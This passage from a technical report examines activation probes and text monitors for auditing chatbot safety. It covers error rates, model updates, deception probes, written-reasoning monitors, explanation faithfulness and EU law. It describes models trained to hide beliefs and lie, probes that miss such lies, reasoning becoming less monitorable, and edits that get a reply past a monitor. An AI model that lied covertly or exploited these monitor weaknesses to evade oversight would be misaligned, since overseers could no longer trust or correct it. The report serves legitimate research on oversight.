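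Both guarantees assume that the labelled responses come from the same distribution as future traffic, and AgentDojo shows what can happen when they do not. A threshold set on recipe questions would have no guarantee for questions about medication. Error rates measured on ordinary traffic also do not apply to traffic from people trying to avoid detection.

### Getting the same verdict twice

An auditor may need to reproduce an alarm, for instance after a user complains, but error rates can hide changes in individual verdicts. In experiments from September 2026, Khatri found that a probe's verdicts change mostly because the reply changes. When a probe in these experiments read the twentieth generated token, its accuracy differed between two runs by 0.31 percentage points on average, while 2.76% of its individual verdicts changed. About as many verdicts went from negative to positive (6,671)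 as from positive to negative (6,813), so the changes nearly cancelled out in the total.

How often the text changes depends on the number format. In bfloat16, a compact format, two runs that differed only in how many texts the processor handled together had diverged by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. With 32-bit numbers, which round far more finely, the texts never diverged and none of the 201,960 verdicts changed.

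Khatri trained the probes to classify film reviews and spam messages, and ran the texts in batches of at most 16. Safety monitors use stricter thresholds on harder cases, and Khatri expects them to be more sensitive. An auditor can avoid most of the problem by saving the reply's exact tokens and running the probe on those instead of regenerating the reply.

### When people disagree about what is unsafe

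Every error rate in this section depends on labels, and people don't always agree on them, as McKenzie and colleagues found when they rated the stakes of conversations themselves.

Small labelling errors matter most when unsafe responses are rare. If labellers mark 1% of safe responses as unsafe in the million-response example, they produce 9,990 wrong labels, far more than the 1,000 responses that really are unsafe. A perfect monitor would flag only those 1,000, so its measured detection rate would be 1,000 / 10,990, or 9%. The opposite mistake can spoil a certificate. If one of the 59 "safe" responses is actually unsafe and gets a very high score, it sets the threshold, and the monitor will miss every unsafe response that scores lower.

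Labellers sometimes disagree without either making a mistake. A labeller without medical training would probably pass the ibuprofen reply, and a pharmacist would probably flag it. If the user's kidney disease were mild, two pharmacists might disagree about whether such a small risk counts as unsafe. Hiring more labellers would measure this disagreement but wouldn't resolve it. The operator has to write a rule for cases like these, for example by deciding whether advice that needs a doctor's approval counts as unsafe when the reply doesn't mention the doctor.

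Researchers often leave disputed cases out of their tests, although a live monitor has to score them too. Lek and colleagues, for example, measured false alarms on one collection using only the prompts marked "harmless" and not those marked "controversial". It would be more informative to report two sets of error rates, one counting disputed responses as safe and the other counting them as unsafe. If a monitor's error rates are low under only one of these counts, it tends to classify disputed responses the way that count does.

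### After a model update

A probe's error rates can also change when the operator updates the model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models to detect harmful requests, high stakes, personal information, or requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and retested the unchanged probes.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, caused a drop that large in 43–54% of tests, depending on the technique. In about one test in seven, it left the AUROC below 0.70. Probes for personal information degraded most, partly because some of the fine-tuning was meant to change how the model handles such information.

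A small fall in AUROC could hide a much larger loss of detection. Across all updates, the median AUROC of the high-stakes probes fell by only 0.014, but the share of cases they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points. In most tests, the probes read the end of the prompt. In a smaller comparison, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the response and by 0.030 for those that read the prompt, which is a bad sign for live audits of responses.

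An operator who only counts alarms would probably not notice such a loss. In the example with a 1% false positive rate, the monitor raises 10,890 alarms per million responses. If an update cuts its detection rate from 90% to 45%, the total falls to 10,440, a 4% drop that the operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

The information usually survives the update in a different form. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The operator runs the same texts through the old and new models, fits a formula that converts the new activations into the old ones, and gives the converted activations to the original probe. This worked in all 111 tests where a probe needed repair, although Duan counted a repair as successful if it regained half the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70.

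That standard concerns ranking, so a repaired probe may meet it and still score safe responses higher or lower than before. The operator therefore has to recheck the threshold on safe responses from the updated model, using at least 2,995 of them for a 0.1% limit.

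## What internal readings do and do not say about the response

Even with a well-tested threshold, a probe measures a property of the model's activations, while the auditor wants to know whether the response could hurt someone. The two are often correlated, because a model has to process the subject of bombs to write bomb-making instructions. But a probe can measure the activations correctly and still lead the auditor to the wrong verdict on the response.

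### Four combinations of signal and response

Suppose a probe detects whether a model is processing harm-related content. Its signal can be present or absent, and the response can be harmful or harmless:

| | Harmful response | Harmless response |
|---|---|---|
| Signal present | A plan for poisoning a relative | A history lesson about poison in ancient Rome |
| Signal absent | Ibuprofen for the user with kidney disease | A recipe for low-salt soup |

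The probe correctly detects that the history lesson is about poison. It may also be right about the ibuprofen reply, which is a sincere error. A better probe for the same signal would not correct either verdict.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 responses, 40 deal with harmful subjects. Four of those 40 are harmful, and six of the other 960 are harmful because of ordinary mistakes. A perfect detector of harm-related content would flag exactly those 40. It would catch four of the ten harmful responses, and 90% of its flags would be false alarms.

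A deception probe can flag a correct answer as readily as a lie. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 models factual questions with an instruction to answer either honestly or falsely. Every response to the instruction to answer falsely was labelled "deceptive", although in 29–41% of them the answer was correct. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe detected actual lies and these correct answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.999. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the state the deceptive prompt puts the model in. That state could include an intention to deceive, or it could simply reflect the instruction.

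*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports bad responses that internal readings did not flag. Its lie detector for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.98 and was almost perfect on lies the model was instructed to tell, but it flagged only 2% of the lies the model told without instruction. The figure for an 8-billion-parameter model was 9%. The paper does not treat this as strong evidence of a broken detector, because the missed lies were subtle. It is still a serious gap for a live audit, since users rarely ask a chatbot to lie to them.

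### Information that is present, used or decisive

A developer who investigates the ibuprofen reply might find that a probe can detect the user's kidney disease in the activations. It would be tempting to conclude that the model knew about the disease and ignored it, but the probe supports only the first of three claims:

- The information is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations.
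- The model uses the information, so its replies would change if the information did.
- The information caused this particular response.

A toy model makes the difference concrete. Suppose it computes four numbers, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. *B* records back pain, *U* records a stomach ulcer, and both *K* and *C* record kidney disease. It recommends ibuprofen when this total is above zero:

total = 2*B* − 3*K* − 3*U* + 0*C*

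A probe that reads *C* identifies every user with kidney disease, but *C* has a weight of zero, so changing it never affects the reply. The model does use *K*. For a user with back pain and kidney disease, the total is −1 and the model does not recommend ibuprofen. If the developer sets *K* to 0, the total rises to 2 and the model recommends ibuprofen.

If the user also has an ulcer, the total is −4. Setting *K* to 0 raises it only to −1, and the model still withholds ibuprofen. The model uses the kidney information in general, but removing it would not have changed this response.

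Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that the information can be decoded, it is enough for the probe to be accurate on conversations outside the training set, provided it has not learned a shortcut such as the word "kidney". To show that the model uses the information, the developer has to change it inside the model across many conversations and observe whether the replies change. To support a claim about one response, she has to make the change in that conversation and hold everything else fixed. She should also make random changes of the same size for comparison, because a large enough disturbance can alter a reply whatever it represents.

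In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a model played a game about a secret bit, a 0 or a 1, and probes could recover the truth from its activations at the point where it answered. The paper claims only "linear recoverability at the answer position, not preserved functional belief". That is, the truth was still readable there, but the model may not have held it as a belief that guided its behaviour.

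Knowing which internal features cause a model's behavior can also help predict that behavior. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether models would answer correctly on tasks such as manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One method checked whether the model had computed the intermediate values that a correct solution depends on, and another used those values to make the prediction. Both predicted correctness on unfamiliar inputs better than methods that chose features without regard to their causal role. The study measured correctness rather than safety, but it suggests that looking for causal features could make a probe less dependent on shortcuts.

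An operator can test interventions on the model's internal states before deployment. During a conversation, an intervention requires recomputing at least part of the reply, so most live monitors only report what can be decoded from those states, without testing whether the model used it. This can be enough for a useful alarm, because information that correlates with harm can predict it as long as the correlation holds, but it is not enough to tell a user why the chatbot made a mistake.

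### Why an ideal reader would not need the activations

A model computes its activations from text, so they can't add anything to what the text already determines. Gao states this formally. Let *O* be all the text the model has processed so far, *A* its activations and *Y* the outcome the auditor wants to predict. For a fixed model, *A* = *f*(*O*), and therefore

*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0

The conditional mutual information *I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) measures how much the activations *A* would reduce uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already knows the text *O*. It is zero because *O* determines *A* completely, with *A* = *f*(*O*). Any rule *h*(*A*) for raising an alarm is therefore also a rule about text, *h*(*f*(*O*)), so the best possible rule based on text is at least as good as the best possible rule based on activations.

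This "ideal reader" has to know the function *f*, including the model's billions of learned parameters, and be able to compute it, which in practice means running a copy of the model. A guard model that reads the same conversation lacks the model's parameters and training, and a classifier that counts words has much less information.

Activations can help a reader with limited time or computing power because they may contain results the model has already computed from the text. A list of a thousand numbers determines their sum, but someone with five seconds to answer would benefit from having the sum written at the bottom. Similarly, an activation may already combine information about a disease in the first message with information about a drug in the twentieth. Activations also reflect how this particular model is responding, which a different model can only infer from the text.

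The argument changes when the auditor sees only part of *O*, because the activations may then contain information that the visible text lacks. Chatbots often receive hidden instructions from the operator, documents from a search, or notes from earlier conversations. If an auditor sees only the last exchange in the ibuprofen case, she cannot know about the kidney disease. If one in twenty users who have this exact exchange has kidney disease, she can estimate only a 5% risk for each of them from the visible text. With a probe that read the disease perfectly from the activations, she could identify which users were in danger, although showing her the whole conversation would be a simpler solution.

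A probe can also look better than it is when it is compared with a monitor that receives less input. Kumar compared probes with a classifier that used word statistics, and the probes' AUROC was higher by 0.44 to 0.52. The text classifier therefore scored between about 0.48 and 0.56, close to guessing. A classifier given the instruction to lie would presumably have done very well, so much of this gap may come from the difference in input.

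### Text and activations at the same moment

A fair comparison gives both monitors the same conversation up to the same point. Gao did this in the four settings where, as the previous section described, the resulting alarms fell short of the target. These are the AUROCs for the text monitor, the probe and a combination of the two:

| Setting | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
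| Refusals | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| AgentDojo, last token | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 |

Activations have the higher AUROC in every row, but the evidence that adding them to a text monitor improves it is convincing only for high-stakes inputs and refusals. In ST-WebAgentBench, combining the two improved on text alone by 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.06. In AgentDojo, adding activations slightly lowered the AUROC on the development data. On the test data, the text monitor and the combined monitor caught the same unsafe cases at the 10% limit on false alarms.

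The text monitor for refusals was stronger than the one for high-stakes inputs. The high-stakes monitor used only word statistics, so a good guard model might have removed the advantage of adding activations. The refusal monitor also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the gain from activations is more impressive there. Some of the refusal test requests had also appeared in the training data, but the gain remained when Gao left them out, with an AUROC of 0.943 for text and activations combined and 0.907 for text alone.

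Activations may predict refusals better than they predict an agent's success. A refusal depends on the behavior of one small Llama model, which may already be likely to refuse before it generates any text. An agent's success depends on many later steps and on websites or tools outside the model, and its current activations can't reflect events that haven't happened yet.

None of these four experiments tested whether a finished chatbot reply was harmful. The comparison by Guan and colleagues did concern responses, and in it Qwen3Guard did slightly better than the best probe. Together the results suggest that activations are most useful when the goal is to predict what a particular model is about to do, or when the alternative text monitor is weak.

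### Probes for deception

An internal signal would seem most valuable for detecting deception, because a good lie looks like an honest answer. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) introduced an influential set of probes for this purpose. The best-known probe was trained on true statements of fact. Each statement appeared twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, and the instruction determined the label. A second probe was trained on role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

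The original study reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, reproduced this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scored each response by averaging its token scores, but the code set the detection threshold from individual token scores pooled across all harmless responses. When Cooney and colleagues based the threshold on each response's average score instead, the detection rate on role-play scenarios fell to 73.2%.

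They then tested the method on two kinds of lies. For the first, they chose trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then used 64 prompts to make it lie. Across 31 models, the probe did better on more capable ones. For the second, they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine word forms when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers labelled a denial as a lie only if the model's written reasoning showed that it held the hidden belief.

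On these trained liars, the probe's median balanced accuracy fell to 0.52, from 0.85 on prompted lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it lets through, so guessing gives 0.5. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, which means the probe still ranked lies somewhat above honest answers. But an auditor using its threshold would have done about as well by guessing.

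Cooney and colleagues also built a probe that reads the activations while the model answers the question "Did you lie in the last message?" It reached 0.65 on the trained liars and 0.81 on prompted lies. When they gave a model the gender secret through a prompt instead of training, the probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the training itself probably made the lies harder to detect.

#### What the probes may have learned

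von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether such probes track truth or something that usually accompanies it. They had three models answer questions as ordinary assistants and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a conspiracy theorist. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the same model consistently said as an assistant. A lie in this sense need not involve any intention to deceive.

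The best-known of the 2025 probes separated true from false answers on Llama-3.3-70B with an AUROC of 0.862. But each true answer followed the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", while each false one followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character instruction, the AUROC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. The role-play probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.941 to 0.819.

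Whether an answer follows instructions seems to explain part of this. In another test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probes then scored a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". On such pairs, the best-known probe had an AUROC of 0.170, so it usually rated the wrong answer in the right brackets as more honest. Its training had linked honesty with following instructions, or at least had never separated the two.

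Better training data helped a great deal. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts and on questions for which the instruction required a false answer, and it reached 0.976 when both answers followed the same character instruction. They designed the training data around the same confounders they tested, and they expect to find others. On one Gemma model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all their tests for known confounders almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the characters.

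Looking for one probe that catches every kind of deception may also be a mistake. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC by 0.032 with a single universal probe and by 0.108 when they matched probes to types of deception. They chose the best matches after seeing the results, so an operator would get the larger gain only by knowing in advance which type to expect. Kumar found that a probe trained on instructed lies could have an AUROC as low as 0.147 on cases where a model contradicted its own apparent beliefs, which means the probe usually ranked deceptive and honest responses the wrong way round.

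#### Whether the labels describe deception

All these figures depend on someone deciding which responses are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. By strategic deception they mean a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They see three common problems:

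- The behaviour may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice need not be trying to make Alice believe anything.
- The model may be playing a part. When a test cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president, its reply included descriptions of its posture and facial expression, as in a novel. The test would still count the reply as dishonest.
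- The prompt may change what the model believes. After an instruction told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, the researchers found it very hard to talk it out of this. Its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

Careful datasets have these problems too. Cooney and colleagues had a language model recheck the labels in one published dataset, in which a model supposedly lied to avoid helping with a weapon. The checking model disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of the labels for honest answers. Asking the model about its motives doesn't solve this. When they asked the ordinary version of Llama-3.3-70B whether it had a hidden objective, it answered "yes", although nobody had trained it to have one.

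Even a perfect deception detector would find no deception in the ibuprofen reply. Smith and colleagues point out that a model can state a falsehood because it is mistaken, for instance about an event after its training ended, and that a detector of known falsehoods shouldn't be expected to flag such errors. A low deception score is therefore no evidence that medical advice is correct.

### Written reasoning as another window

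A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning does not need access to the model's activations. For models trained to lie, such a monitor was the best method Cooney and colleagues tested. The monitor, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the reasoning and the answer but not the hidden instructions, and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours this monitor, because the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. On prompted lies, the monitor scored above 0.9 for most reasoning models but only 0.53 for Llama-3.3-70B, which does not write out its reasoning in this way.

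Smith and colleagues consider written reasoning a sound source of evidence about current models, which struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. They expect this evidence to become less reliable because future models may do more of their reasoning within a single pass through their layers, write it in a disguised form, or reason in activations instead of words. Also, if developers reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning while behaving as before.

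There are signs that models' written reasoning is already becoming less useful for oversight. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is less monitorable, meaning that readers are less likely to spot misbehaviour in it. This strengthens the case for research on internal signals, but it doesn't make existing probes more accurate. It also makes probes harder to test, because researchers have relied on written reasoning to identify lies. If they label an answer deceptive only when the reasoning admits it, they can't tell whether a probe would catch a model that never writes down its intentions.

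### Judging the response or judging the model

One view holds that safety depends on the output and its context, and that a live audit should judge outputs directly. On this view, the ibuprofen reply is unsafe whatever happened inside the model. von Klinski and colleagues reason similarly when they count a character's falsehoods as lies, since users see the same incorrect claim whatever the model's reasons. Developers can also measure many kinds of bad behaviour without a theory of what the model intends. Smith and colleagues give the example of flattery, which can mislead people badly but which ordinary behavioural tests can detect.

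The opposing view is that some risks appear inside a model before they appear in its outputs. The model that hid its belief about the user's gender replied that it had no such information. An honest model would have written the same thing, so nobody could tell the two apart from that sentence alone. The information argument doesn't remove this difficulty, because it assumes an ideal reader who knows the model's parameters, and here the secret came from training rather than from the conversation. A model with a dangerous hidden aim could also behave well until it had an opportunity to act. Cooney and colleagues add that a single harmful action might be a mistake that is unlikely to recur, whereas evidence of a harmful goal would be a reason to expect more harmful actions.

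Internal readings can reveal deception only if it leaves a consistent trace in the activations, and it may not. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a chess program's habit of playing a certain kind of attack. An opponent can recognise the pattern, but the program may contain nothing that represents it, because each move results from a separate search through possible positions. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), existing detectors that work on one kind of lie often fail on another, particularly when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie, which is when internal signals are most needed.

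The disagreement is partly about what the audit is for. An auditor deciding whether a user should take a painkiller needs only the conversation and some medical knowledge. But a model's past replies may not be enough to decide whether it can be trusted with a company's computer systems next month. Cooney and colleagues think current detectors are far from supporting confident claims about a model's beliefs, but that weaker signals could still help as one tool among several.

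The truth of a few responses depends on the model's internal state. "I don't know your gender" and "I tried my best on this test" are claims about the model itself, so checking them against facts outside the model is not enough. Answers to most user questions, such as which painkiller to buy, can be checked against outside facts alone.

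## What an explanation of a safety judgement must provide

If a chatbot withholds the ibuprofen reply, the woman who asked about her back will want to know why. She may be asking why the monitor raised an alarm or why the chatbot recommended an unsuitable drug, and these questions need separate answers.

### Why the alarm, and why the reply

A monitor that is a language model reading the transcript may flag a reply because it recommends ibuprofen and the user's first message mentions kidney disease. The chatbot may have recommended ibuprofen because the mention of kidney disease had little influence on its output after twenty messages, or because its training data is full of similar answers about back pain. An engineer can't tell which of these happened from knowing why the monitor flagged the reply.

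The two questions are easier to confuse when the monitor is a probe, because a probe reads the chatbot's own activations. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 medical cases. Doctors had labelled 144 as hazards, including drugs unsuitable for people with kidney problems. A probe separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model identified only 65 of the 144 hazards in its own replies.

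If this probe raised an alarm on one of the 79 hazards the model missed, the hazard signal in the activations would explain the alarm but not the bad reply, because the same signal must also be present in most of the cases the model handled correctly.

Part of the 0.982 may also come from recognising the source of a case rather than the hazard in it. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source would reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

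Every explanation should make clear whether it is about the monitor's judgement or the chatbot's reply. An operator who confuses the two may repair the wrong system, because a false alarm calls for a change to the monitor and a dangerous reply calls for a change to the chatbot.

### What to include

An explanation of an alarm should begin with the rule the monitor applied. Without it, a reader who disagrees can't tell whether the monitor misapplied a sensible rule or correctly applied a bad one. The rule should be stated specifically enough to check. For example, a pharmacist can judge whether a reply contains "advice that conflicts with a condition the user has mentioned", but "unsafe medical content" is too vague to help.

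The explanation also has to identify the passage that triggered the alarm and the context that made it a problem. A reviewer who saw only the sentence recommending ibuprofen would probably overturn the alarm. If the explanation also shows the user's first message, she can check in seconds how the recommendation conflicts with it, without rereading the whole conversation.

An explanation that reports a score must also give the threshold and an error rate. For someone reviewing a single alarm, the most useful figure is the share of similar alarms that turned out to be correct. The operator can estimate this share by having experts check a sample of alarms raised under the same rule in the same kind of conversation.

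An explanation should also include what change to the conversation would have reversed the verdict. If removing the mention of kidney disease would have prevented the alarm, the user can see that the decision depended on it. She may then notice that the verdict was wrong, perhaps because she was writing about her father's kidneys rather than her own. The operator has to find such changes by running the monitor again on an edited conversation, rather than guess the result.

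If a monitor blocks a request for help with a weapon, the edit that would reverse its verdict is also a way around the monitor, so an operator can reasonably show that edit only to reviewers. This reason doesn't apply to the ibuprofen reply, because the user has nothing to gain by getting past the check.

Finally, the explanation must include how to contest the decision. It should include who will review the case, what the user can add and when she will get an answer. The operator needs to save the reply's exact tokens and the monitor's version for the reviewer. An appeal that only reruns the same monitor on the same text would almost always return the same verdict.

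### Convincing or accurate

An explanation can include all of this and still misdescribe how the monitor reached its verdict. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's decision. Researchers often conflate the two.

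Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component that writes explanations and was trained on human-written ones. Its explanations will sound right to people because it learned to produce ones like theirs, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the system made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this especially dangerous when the reader has power over someone. If a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse than any other kind.

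A monitor that combines a probe with a text classifier could mislead in the same way. With the weights in Anthropic's system, a probe total of 3 and a classifier total of 0.5 give a combined score of 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 1.875. The classifier contributes 0.225 of that, or 12%. If a language model replaced the classifier and also explained its score, the explanation could be fluent but would cover only that 12%, leaving out the probe's contribution.

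People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also advise against testing explanations by comparing them with correct answers, because explanations must cover the system's mistakes too. A faithful explanation of a false alarm may look silly. If the word "kill" caused a monitor to flag a question about stopping a Python program, the explanation should give that reason. An engineer would learn more from it than from a plausible but unfaithful explanation about violence.

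They are equally wary of methods that are meant to be interpretable by design. Researchers once treated attention weights as directly showing what a model relied on, but later studies cast doubt on that. The same caution applies to a monitor whose whole rule fits on one line, since the names of its features may be wrong even if the rule is exact.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The most direct test is to remove the cited evidence and see whether the verdict changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures of this kind. Comprehensiveness is how much the result changes when the tester removes the cited evidence, and sufficiency is how well the cited evidence reproduces the result alone. With *s* for the monitor's score, a tester can calculate them as

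comprehensiveness = *s*(whole conversation) − *s*(conversation without the evidence)

sufficiency gap = *s*(whole conversation) − *s*(evidence alone)

Suppose the ibuprofen conversation scores 0.93 against a threshold of 0.80, and the explanation cites the mention of kidney disease and the recommendation of ibuprofen. Removing both passages lowers the score to 0.05, so comprehensiveness is 0.88. The two passages alone score 0.90, only 0.03 below the full conversation. These results support the explanation if removing other text has less effect. For example, if removing random passages of the same length lowers the score by 0.02 on average, the cited passages clearly matter.

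The random comparison can change what a tester concludes. Basu and colleagues also tested Steerling-8B, a model that processes text through thousands of named medical concepts, on the 200 cases that doctors had written. When they switched off the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard, the model caught 17 of the 85 hazards it had previously missed and missed 25 of the 47 it had previously caught. When they switched off random concepts instead, it caught 26 of the first group and missed 29 of the second. The difference between the targeted and random results was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not show that the targeted concepts controlled the model's judgement. The experiment concerned why a model answered as it did, but someone testing a monitor can also mistake the effects of general disruption for evidence about the monitor.

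Removal tests have a weakness that matters for the painkiller case. Explanations that mark important words usually assume that each part of a text contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg list this assumption without endorsing it. Here the danger comes from a combination:

| Text the monitor reads | Score | Fall from 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease and ibuprofen | 0.93 | – |
| Ibuprofen only | 0.08 | 0.85 |
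| Kidney disease only | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.88 |

Removing each passage on its own lowers the score by amounts that add up to 1.68, nearly twice the fall from removing both. No division of the score between the two passages would describe this correctly, so the explanation has to identify the pair.

Repetition causes the opposite problem. If the user mentioned her kidneys in her first message and again in her ninth, removing only one mention might leave the score at 0.93, and both would then look irrelevant. The tester has to remove every mention together.

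Deleting text can also change the score simply by making the conversation odd. It is often better to replace "kidney disease" with something harmless, such as "hay fever", and leave the rest alone. For a probe, the tester must feed the edited conversation through the chatbot to get new activations, while keeping the reply's tokens fixed. Otherwise the chatbot might write a different reply, and the test would no longer be about the original alarm.

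An explanation can also be tested without removing anything. If the explanation is a rule that can make decisions, the tester can count how often its decisions match the monitor's. If it is written in words, people can try to predict the monitor's verdict from the conversation and the explanation. A third test checks consistency. If a user writes that her back "aches" instead of "hurts" and the verdict stays the same, the explanation should too.

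No explanation method passes every test on every input, because explanations simplify the process they describe. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful. A method might be good enough for one task or group of inputs but not for others. An operator could, for example, report that the cited evidence passed the removal test in 94% of medication alarms and 60% of alarms about self-harm. When an explanation fails, it would be more honest to tell the user that the reason is unknown than to send the explanation anyway.

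### Who is reading

Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should say who can act on an explanation and which decision it supports. A radiologist, in their example, needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant features and has little use for a list of pixels. Four people might read about the ibuprofen alarm, each with a different decision to make:

| Reader | Decision | Most useful information |
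|---|---|---|
| User | Whether to buy the drug, ask elsewhere or appeal | The conflict in plain words, how often such alarms are right, how to get a review |
| Human reviewer | Whether to uphold the alarm | The whole conversation, the cited passages, the results of removing them |
| Engineer | What to change | Scores for each token, software versions, edits that reverse the verdict, evidence about why the chatbot wrote the reply |
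| Regulator | Whether the system as a whole is acceptable | Error rates for each kind of harm, results of faithfulness tests, outcomes of appeals |

Of the four readers, the engineer has the most use for an account of why the chatbot wrote the reply. The user might be curious about it, but it would not help her choose a painkiller. A regulator learns little from one alarm, however well explained, because a company could pick a flattering example. Orgad and colleagues note that these readers also depend on one another. For instance, if pharmacists keep finding that the explanations cite irrelevant passages, the engineers learn that the monitor has a fault.

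### Better decisions or more confidence

Companies often justify explanations by saying they help human reviewers catch the monitor's mistakes. Researchers usually test this by measuring how well people do their task with and without explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 2019 study by Feng and Boyd-Graber that did this with people answering trivia questions.

An unfaithful explanation can improve users' decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answer.

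Explanations can also make reviewers agree with alarms more often without making their decisions more accurate. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 alarms, of which 60 are correct. With the alarm alone, she upholds 48 of the correct ones and rejects 24 of the 40 false ones, so she makes 72 right decisions. With a persuasive explanation, she upholds 57 of the correct alarms but rejects only 15 of the false ones. She still makes 72 right decisions, though she may feel much surer of her judgement. More users lose a harmless reply because she upholds more false alarms.

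There is some evidence that such trust is a problem. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 2019 study by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts tended to trust explanations too much. Basu and colleagues cite an argument by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam that explanations added after the fact offer "false hope" in healthcare, because they don't reliably show when a model is wrong. Neither the study nor the argument provides an error rate for people who review chatbot alarms.

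An operator could measure that rate by randomly dividing reviewers into three groups. One would see only the alarm, another would also see an explanation that had passed the removal test, and the third would see the alarm with a fluent explanation written without any information about the monitor. All three would judge the same mixture of correct and false alarms and state how confident they were. If the fluent explanations raised confidence as much as the tested ones but led reviewers to uphold more false alarms, confidence would be a poor guide to accuracy. The operator would have to report results for correct and false alarms separately, because a combined total could hide a change like the drop from 24 rejections to 15.

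### What European law requires

Two EU laws give people a right to reasons for some automated decisions. Neither clearly covers a chatbot reply that a monitor has blocked.

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

The article gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* contains the full text, which sets several conditions:

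- The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which leaves out one of the listed categories for this purpose.
- It must have legal effects on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way.
- The person must consider the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law may already provide the same right.

The duty falls on the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. A typical case would be a bank that refused a loan based on a high-risk system's output. The duty probably would not apply to a general chatbot that withholds a painkiller recommendation, because its monitor is unlikely to be an Annex III system and losing one reply rarely affects someone as much as a legal decision does.

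It is not clear when the right in Article 86 starts to apply. The copy of *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, but it predates the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments from July 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the amendments postponed the duties in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it may have kept its original date. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III, so the right may have little practical effect until they apply.

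Article 86 does not mention error rates, faithfulness or an appeal. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that explanations under the article must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That is a sensible reading of its purpose, but the article sets up no procedure for challenging a decision.

#### Article 17 of the Digital Services Act

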